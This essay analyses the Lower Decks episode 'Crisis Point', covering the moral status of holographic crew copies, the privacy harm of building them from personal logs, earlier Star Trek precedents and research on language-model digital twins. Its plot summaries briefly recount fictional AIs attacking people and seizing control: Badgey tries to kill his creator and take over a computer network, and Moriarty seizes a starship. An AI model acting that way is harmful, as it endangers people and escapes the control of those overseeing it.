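Shempo is the only hologram in Mariner's film who seems to know about the casting. He announces that Boimler was supposed to play him and says, "I don't want to be doing this!" The line is a joke about Boimler, but taken literally, it makes Shempo the only member of the cast who objects to his part, although he isn't based on anyone's logs.

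Still, failing to notice a simulation is poor evidence of having no mind. In "Ship in a Bottle", Picard, Data and Barclay spend much of the story unaware that they are in a simulated Enterprise, and Data works it out only because La Forge is using the wrong hand. By the end, Moriarty is as ignorant of his surroundings as Billups is, but viewers don't conclude that he has stopped thinking. Moriarty also had help when he first discovered that he was in a simulation. La Forge's careless order gave him access to the computer and enough intelligence to beat Data, neither of which Billups was given.

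The holodeck may even keep its characters ignorant. In *Voyager*'s "Spirit Folk" (2000), filters normally stop the people of a simulated Irish village from noticing anything out of place, but the filters develop a fault and the villagers grow suspicious of their visitors. If Boimler's program uses similar filters, they would explain Billups's lack of curiosity, and we could infer very little about Billups from it.

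A victim doesn't have to ask for life to lose something by dying, since people who are asleep don't ask either. The simulated officers fight, hide and evacuate, as creatures that want to live normally do. Not knowing that they are simulated may also spare them some misery. The simulated Billups walks off happy, while Moriarty, who knows what he is, tells Picard that he cannot bear to be "trapped in a world I know to be nothing but illusion" (TrekCore, *Episode Quotes*).

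### The argument from no relevant difference

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza give the general form of the case in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argue that if one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another doesn't, some relevant difference between them must explain it. There could be artificial beings who don't differ from humans in any relevant way, and they would deserve the same consideration as humans. Schwitzgebel and Garza count only psychological and social differences as relevant, so what a being is made of and who made it don't matter.

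Schwitzgebel and Garza also reject the idea that a creator may do as he likes with his creation. Suppose you own a robot with a fully human mind, and it costs ten dollars a month to maintain. The robot wouldn't have existed without you, but that doesn't entitle you to kill it because you would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers, much as parents do. If they are right and the simulated crew are persons, both ensigns would have had special duties to them, and it is no defense that Boimler created them for interview practice or that Mariner wrote the film they died in.

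The argument is conditional. It concerns possible beings and doesn't establish whether the simulated Billups is one of them. Anyone who denies that he is one needs to name a relevant difference between him and the real Billups. The obvious candidate is that the real Billups has experiences, while the copy only behaves as though he does.

Mind Matters (2020), a site skeptical of thinking machines, supports this reply by noting that a clever bird can fool a listener by repeating words it doesn't understand, so the listener's belief doesn't settle the question. The site prefers the Lovelace test, which requires creativity that the programming doesn't already contain. The simulated Mariner's trick with the self-destruct looks creative, and it surprises the real Mariner. But her program draws on the diaries of a resourceful officer who breaks rules for fun, so it's hard to rule out that the trick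 was already in it. A machine could also pass a test of creativity without feeling anything.

The reply works better against the simulated crew than against Moriarty, because Boimler built his program to imitate particular people. Schwitzgebel himself, writing with Jeremy Pober in 2024, argued that when designers build a machine to mimic the outward signs of consciousness, those signs stop being good evidence that it is conscious. On the wrecked bridge, Vindicta tells the simulated Freeman to give up her "loving captain" act, and Freeman shouts back, "It's not an act! I'm overflowing with love and affection!" She may mean it, but the real Freeman would presumably say much the same, so an accurate copy with no feelings would say it too.

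This weakens the evidence that the simulated crew have minds, but it isn't evidence that they lack them. To copy how a person would respond to anything, the computer might have to reproduce much of what goes on inside that person, or it might have a method that takes less computation. The episode never explains how the program works, and the animation can't settle the question because both Mariners are drawings voiced by Tawny Newsome. A viewer who feels sure that only one of them has an inner life is relying on the plot.

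Louvois had the same gap in her evidence and still ruled for Data. Her caution would have been easy to apply here, at least to the killing, since Mariner could have found another outlet and Tendi had already asked her to stop. Applied to every hologram, though, it would forbid most of what people do on holodecks, and Iden's miners suggest that much of that restriction would be unnecessary. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose avoiding the problem by not making beings whose moral status is unclear. Boimler only wanted to know how Freeman would take his interview answers, and that didn't require a chief engineer who could make friends.

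### Badgey

Three weeks before "Crisis Point", *Lower Decks* had shown a hologram with a clear will of his own. Badgey is a training assistant that Rutherford designed, and Memory Alpha describes him as an "anthropomorphic Starfleet insignia". In "Terminal Provocations", the holodeck malfunctions and Badgey tries to murder Rutherford and Tendi, who survive by switching the program to a frozen wilderness. Mike McMahan had sketched a Starfleet badge and thought it could be something like Moriarty. The writers then discussed what Moriarty did for *The Next Generation* and how to do the same in *Lower Decks*.

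Badgey returns in the season finale, a week after "Crisis Point". Rutherford needs a computer virus, and Badgey supplies it, then sets off a self-destruct in the hope of killing him. Shaxs dies getting Rutherford out. In the fourth season Badgey tries to take over the Federation's computer network and becomes a higher form of life in the process. So the writers gave a holographic badge memory, resentment and ambition, but never had anyone ask whether the copies of the crew might have them too. Rutherford and Tendi had particular reason to ask, because they had recently run for their lives from Badgey.

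The characters never ask whether killing the simulated crew is murder, partly because the question would spoil the jokes about Ransom's and Shaxs's deaths. Another reason may be that holograms in Star Trek tend to get attention by becoming dangerous. Moriarty seized the Enterprise twice, and Iden's people killed a shipload of hunters. The simulated crew never threaten anyone outside the film, so nobody has to negotiate with them.

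The finale also introduces Peanut Hamper, a new ensign on the Cerritos and a small robot whose sentience nobody questions. When the crew need someone to carry the virus to the enemy ship, she refuses to risk her life and leaves. In the previous episode, the simulated Mariner stayed aboard an exploding ship for her crew, yet nobody on the real Cerritos asks whether she was a person.

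## The case that copying the crew wronged the people copied

The living officers of the Cerritos are persons, so they can have a complaint against Boimler whether or not the holograms are persons too. He loaded their logs into a computer without asking, though he knew the logs were private. Someone who reads a colleague's diary wrongs the colleague, even if the diary is dull and nobody finds out. Boimler also used the logs to create likenesses of the officers that anyone on the holodeck could question, and Mariner then attacked those likenesses.

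Reviewers differ on how serious Boimler's use of the crew's personal logs is. Phenixx Gaming (2023) calls them "private notes Boimler stole". CBR describes the program as drawing on "Starfleet's own files", which would be less objectionable because officers expect their employer to keep a file on them. The blog Trekking with Dennis accepts that Boimler's purpose is practical but finds his use of the logs "pretty creepy". Christopher L. Bennett, who writes Star Trek novels, commented at Reactor that hacking the logs is "surely against regulations" and would probably get Boimler demoted or thrown out. The episode mentions no such regulation, and nobody catches him.

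The episode does show one character keeping a confidence. When the real Freeman asks Dr. Migleemo what Mariner told him in therapy, he refuses to say. She insists she has a right to know if Mariner is planning something, and when he still refuses, she kicks over his table. Boimler's program makes his refusal almost pointless, because Freeman could have gone to the holodeck and asked a simulated Mariner, who has no counsellor to protect her.

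### How the secret gets out

The real Freeman would never have told Boimler that Mariner is her daughter. The simulated Freeman tells a whole crowd, because in the film Mariner has just died and Freeman no longer has much reason to hide the relationship. She may still be a perfectly accurate copy, since a discreet woman will talk once she believes discretion is pointless, and the film gave the hologram that belief. According to Memory Alpha, Boimler had gone back to find out what to wear, not to look for secrets.

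Boimler is the first to suffer for learning the secret, because the hologram's talk of courts-martial frightens him so badly that he ruins his interview. In his Reactor review, DeCandido blames Boimler's overeagerness, since he learned the secret only because he was trying to please the captain instead of telling her his strengths. That criticism is fair, but it makes it easy to forget the two women whose secret he learned.

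In the next episode, "No Small Parts", Boimler tells Mariner what he knows over an open channel, just as the ship is calling them. The news spreads quickly, and the crew start treating her like royalty, as the blog Small Screen Scrawls recounts. Mariner has spent the season avoiding rank and the attention that goes with it, so this is a loss to her. She and her mother make peace in the same episode, and the exposure does no lasting damage, but Boimler could not have counted on that when he loaded the logs.

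### Boimler's defence

Boimler meant only to rehearse a difficult conversation. People do this in their heads all the time, using whatever they know about the other person, and a boss who is imagined this way has no grounds for complaint. The film was Mariner's idea, and Boimler objected to it.

But Boimler's rehearsal used information the crew had chosen to keep private, which a person rehearsing in his head wouldn't have. He also took far more than he needed, since preparing for an interview with the captain hardly requires the chief engineer's diary. The rehearsal was not entirely fair to others who wanted a place in the workshop either, because Boimler used it to ask the simulated Ransom which cookies to bake for the captain.

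A better argument for the program is that the simulated Mariner helped the real one, but that benefit would excuse at most the use of Mariner's own logs. Ransom and Billups got nothing in return for theirs. Mariner was annoyed to discover that Boimler had included her, though she might well have agreed if he had asked. She could then have had the same argument with herself without anyone reading her mother's logs.

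### Earlier copies of crewmates

Starfleet had faced a similar case in "Hollow Pursuits" (1990), an episode of *The Next Generation*. Reginald Barclay, a shy engineer, fills the holodeck with copies of his superiors. He outfences copies of Picard, Data and La Forge dressed as musketeers, and a copy of the ship's counsellor, Deanna Troi, appears as an adoring "Goddess of Empathy". La Forge finds out first and considers it Barclay's own business. According to Memory Alpha's *Hollow Pursuits (episode)*, Riker says that protocol forbids simulating crew members, La Forge says he knows of no such protocol, and Riker replies that there ought to be one.

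Riker's and Troi's opinions of Barclay's simulation change with how it portrays them. Riker meets a short, squeaky version of himself and deletes it. Troi defends a healthy fantasy life until she sees her own copy, the Goddess, and tells her to "muzzle it!" Barclay's copies don't need to be accurate to offend. Riker objects that his copy makes him ridiculous, whereas the officers of the Cerritos could object that theirs know too much. A reader at Doux Reviews (2015) saw a wider problem in the episode: privacy "doesn't seem to be a core value of Starfleet" if the computer can recreate anyone's voice and approximate personality on request.

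The fullest treatment of the subject begins with "Booby Trap" (1989). The Enterprise is caught in an ancient trap that drains its power, and La Forge consults the records of Leah Brahms, who helped design the engines. At first he hears only a voice. When he asks it to show him something, the holodeck produces a figure of Brahms, and he has the computer add her personality profile. The hologram argues with him, flirts, offers to cook and gives him a back rub. They work out how to save the ship, and she kisses him. A commenter at Mission Log's *Booby Trap* recalls that the computer warned La Forge of a margin of error of around 10 percent. Another wonders whether the flirting came from Brahms's personality or from a holodeck designed to please its customers.

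The real Brahms comes aboard in "Galaxy's Child" (1991) and greets La Forge by complaining that he has fouled up her engines. He invites her to dinner and offers to make her favorite dish, which he learned from the hologram, then pretends to be surprised when she says she likes it. The hologram had not prepared him to find her reserved or married. Doux Reviews (2016) quotes her reaction when she finds the program: "I have been invaded, violated! How dare you use me like this?" La Forge answers that he has offered her nothing but friendship, and by the end of the episode they are laughing about it over a drink.

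DeCandido's rewatch of "Galaxy's Child" calls that ending "morally reprehensible" because the story treats La Forge as being in the right when he ought to apologize. Bennett defended La Forge in the comments. He argued that the hologram began as an expert program, which simulates a specialist's knowledge for use when the specialist is away, and that La Forge never asked for a romance. Bennett thinks people may have whatever fantasies they like about others, as long as they don't force them on those people. He objects to the use of private information, as when a customer in *Deep Space Nine* pays for a hologram with the exact body of an officer, Kira. He argues that La Forge's program used only public records.

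This defence is reasonable for "Booby Trap" but weaker for the dinner invitation, when La Forge used the copy to get closer to the real Brahms. It does not apply to Boimler, who used private records from the start. The two sets of originals also have different complaints. Brahms finds a flattering stranger with her face, and a more accurate program would have spared her some of that, whereas it would only have exposed Freeman further.

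*Voyager*'s "Worst Case Scenario" (1997) is closer to what Mariner does. Some of Voyager's crew used to belong to the Maquis, a rebel group, and Tuvok wrote a simulation in which they mutiny, so that his security officers could train for it. The former rebels got on well with their crewmates, and he abandoned the program in case it caused bad feeling. Others discover it years later and love it. The crew mind being portrayed as villains much less than they do in "Author, Author", perhaps because the program dealt with a danger everyone had known about and didn't mock any individual.

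Seska, a traitor who has since left the ship, had found Tuvok's program and set a trap in it, and Tuvok and his colleague Tom Paris nearly die when they try to write an ending. Boimler also lost control of his program to someone with a grudge, although Mariner was standing next to him and took it over in about a minute. Anyone who copies his colleagues has to consider what the next user will do with the copies.

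Even a person who agrees to be copied may not foresee how the copy will be used. In *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), Captain Cristóbal Rios runs his ship with the help of five holograms who look like him, because he had himself scanned when he installed them. In the episode "Broken Pieces", Rios shuts himself in his cabin, and his crewmate Raffi Musiker questions the holograms together. Each has a fragment of his past, and from these she begins to work out what happened to him aboard his last Starfleet ship. She does this out of concern for him, but in agreeing to the scan Rios had not agreed to let his friends question the holograms about his past.

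### "Exactly the way they would in real life"

Boimler promises that his holograms will respond "exactly the way they would in real life". Rutherford immediately tests this by greeting the simulated Shaxs, who replies, "Don't talk to me, I'm pissed off!" Rutherford is delighted because he had that exact conversation with the real Shaxs an hour earlier.

It is a good joke but a poor test, because Shaxs is often angry and a much cruder program could have predicted the answer. A copy also doesn't need to be very good to get a greeting right.

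The allergy is better evidence, since nobody would guess such a detail. The simulated Ransom knows that Freeman has one, and after his death another hologram, Ensign Jet Manhaver, reveals that it is to chocolate. But nobody checks this with the real Freeman, and the holograms may agree only because they share the same logs. The secret is the most convincing evidence, because Boimler didn't know it and Mariner didn't put it in her script, yet viewers have known since the first episode that it is true.

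The simulated Freeman's order to send the ship off, "Warp me!", is a small joke that may also come from the logs. Commenters at Reactor remembered that the real captain had tried out catchphrases earlier in the season, and one suggested that this was the current favorite in her personal log. If so, the program made public something she was still practising in private.

All of this concerns what the holograms know. They may not act like the real crew, because Mariner has turned the program into an action film, and the holodeck evidently changes both people's behavior and the engineering to suit it. When Boimler carries in a plate of chocolate chip cookies, the simulated Manhaver takes him for an assassin, announces the allergy while tackling him, and later throws him off a cliff. The real Manhaver would presumably have told him to take the cookies away. Rutherford's mass rescue by transporter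 works even though the simulated Billups, who ought to know, says it's impossible.

Boimler's promise could still be true in a narrow sense, if the real officers would behave this way in a world that worked like a film. But then the copies would not help much in predicting what anyone will do on the Cerritos, which is what he wanted them for.

### Imitating real people from their records

Researchers have tried to build something like Boimler's program with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people to make a model answer questions as each of them would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the copies' relative accuracy as 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Relative accuracy is the copy's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency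 when taking the survey twice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports similar scores for interview-based copies, 0.83 from the interviews alone and 0.86 with survey answers added. A model given only demographic facts such as age and sex scored 0.74, so the interviews added less than the headline figure suggests. On economic games, which test choices instead of stated opinions, the copies scored 0.66.

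Other results are less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the copies were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no personal information, and their answers correlated weakly with those of the people they imitated (0.20 on average, where 1 would be perfect). *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used data from more than 2,000 people who had each answered 500 questions. A small model that read a person's full record answered new questions exactly right 57.3 percent of the time. This rose to 62.3 percent when the researchers replaced the full record with a representation that picks out which past answers matter for each new question. Seven years of diaries would pose the same problem on a larger scale, since most entries have nothing to do with cookies or interviews. Today's methods fall well short of "exactly", although the computers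 of 2380 may do better.

### The simulated Mariner as a witness

The simulated Mariner tells Vindicta that she loves the ship, her friends and her mother. Whether this is evidence about the real Mariner depends on where the computer got those feelings.

If the hologram's speech came from the logs, it repeats what Mariner told her own diary over several years, when she had nobody to impress. That would make it strong evidence of how she feels, better than anything she says aloud to Freeman. If it came from the film, the hologram defends the ship because a Star Trek film needs someone to defend it against the villain, and she would love her crew whoever they were. The speech could still do Mariner good, as a line in any film might, but it wouldn't show her anything the computer had learned about her.

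Mariner behaves afterward as though the speech were true, and happily goes with Tendi to stare at the warp core, but her agreement doesn't prove that the copy captured her in particular. A stock heroine can be right about Mariner by luck, much as the survey models achieved most of their accuracy with a few demographic facts. People also readily accept warm descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anyone.

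The details are better evidence than the warmth. The hologram mentions her poor employment prospects, which film heroines seldom do, and the remark fits an officer who has already been through five ships, so it probably came from the logs. The rescue is harder to attribute to the logs, because the plot required a last-second flying kick and a noble death in an explosion, whatever Mariner had written in them. Mariner may well be that brave, but the hologram's heroism is weak evidence of it.

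Someone could have separated the two sources by running Boimler's original program, without the film, and asking the simulated Mariner what she thought of her mother. Her answer would more certainly have come from Mariner's diary, which would have made the test more reliable but also more intrusive.

### Copying Mariner for what she knows

In a later *Lower Decks* story, a villain copies Mariner to get information out of her. The story is *Warp Your Own Way* (2024), a comic written by Ryan North and drawn by Chris Fenoglio in which the reader chooses what happens next. It won the 2025 Hugo Award for Best Graphic Story. Mariner wakes up and decides what kind of coffee to have. Every choice leads to a crisis in which somebody demands the ship's prefix code, a password for controlling the Cerritos remotely. Mariner doesn't know the code, and she dies.

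A hint in one storyline lets the reader work out how to make Mariner order tea instead. On this path, she discovers that a villain has been cloning her, putting each clone through a simulated emergency to make her reveal the code, and killing the clones that fail. No single clone learns enough to escape, so the reader has to carry what one Mariner finds out into another's story until reader and Mariner can outwit the villain.

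These copies are living clones, so killing them is much harder to excuse than anything Mariner does as Vindicta. The threat to the original crew is also more serious, since the villain wants their ship. But like Boimler, the villain puts a copy in an invented situation to learn something the original hasn't agreed to tell. The plan fails because the real Mariner doesn't have the code, so her accurate clones don't either. A captain would have been a better choice, and Boimler had left a simulated one, built from her private logs, on the holodeck, where anyone could question her.
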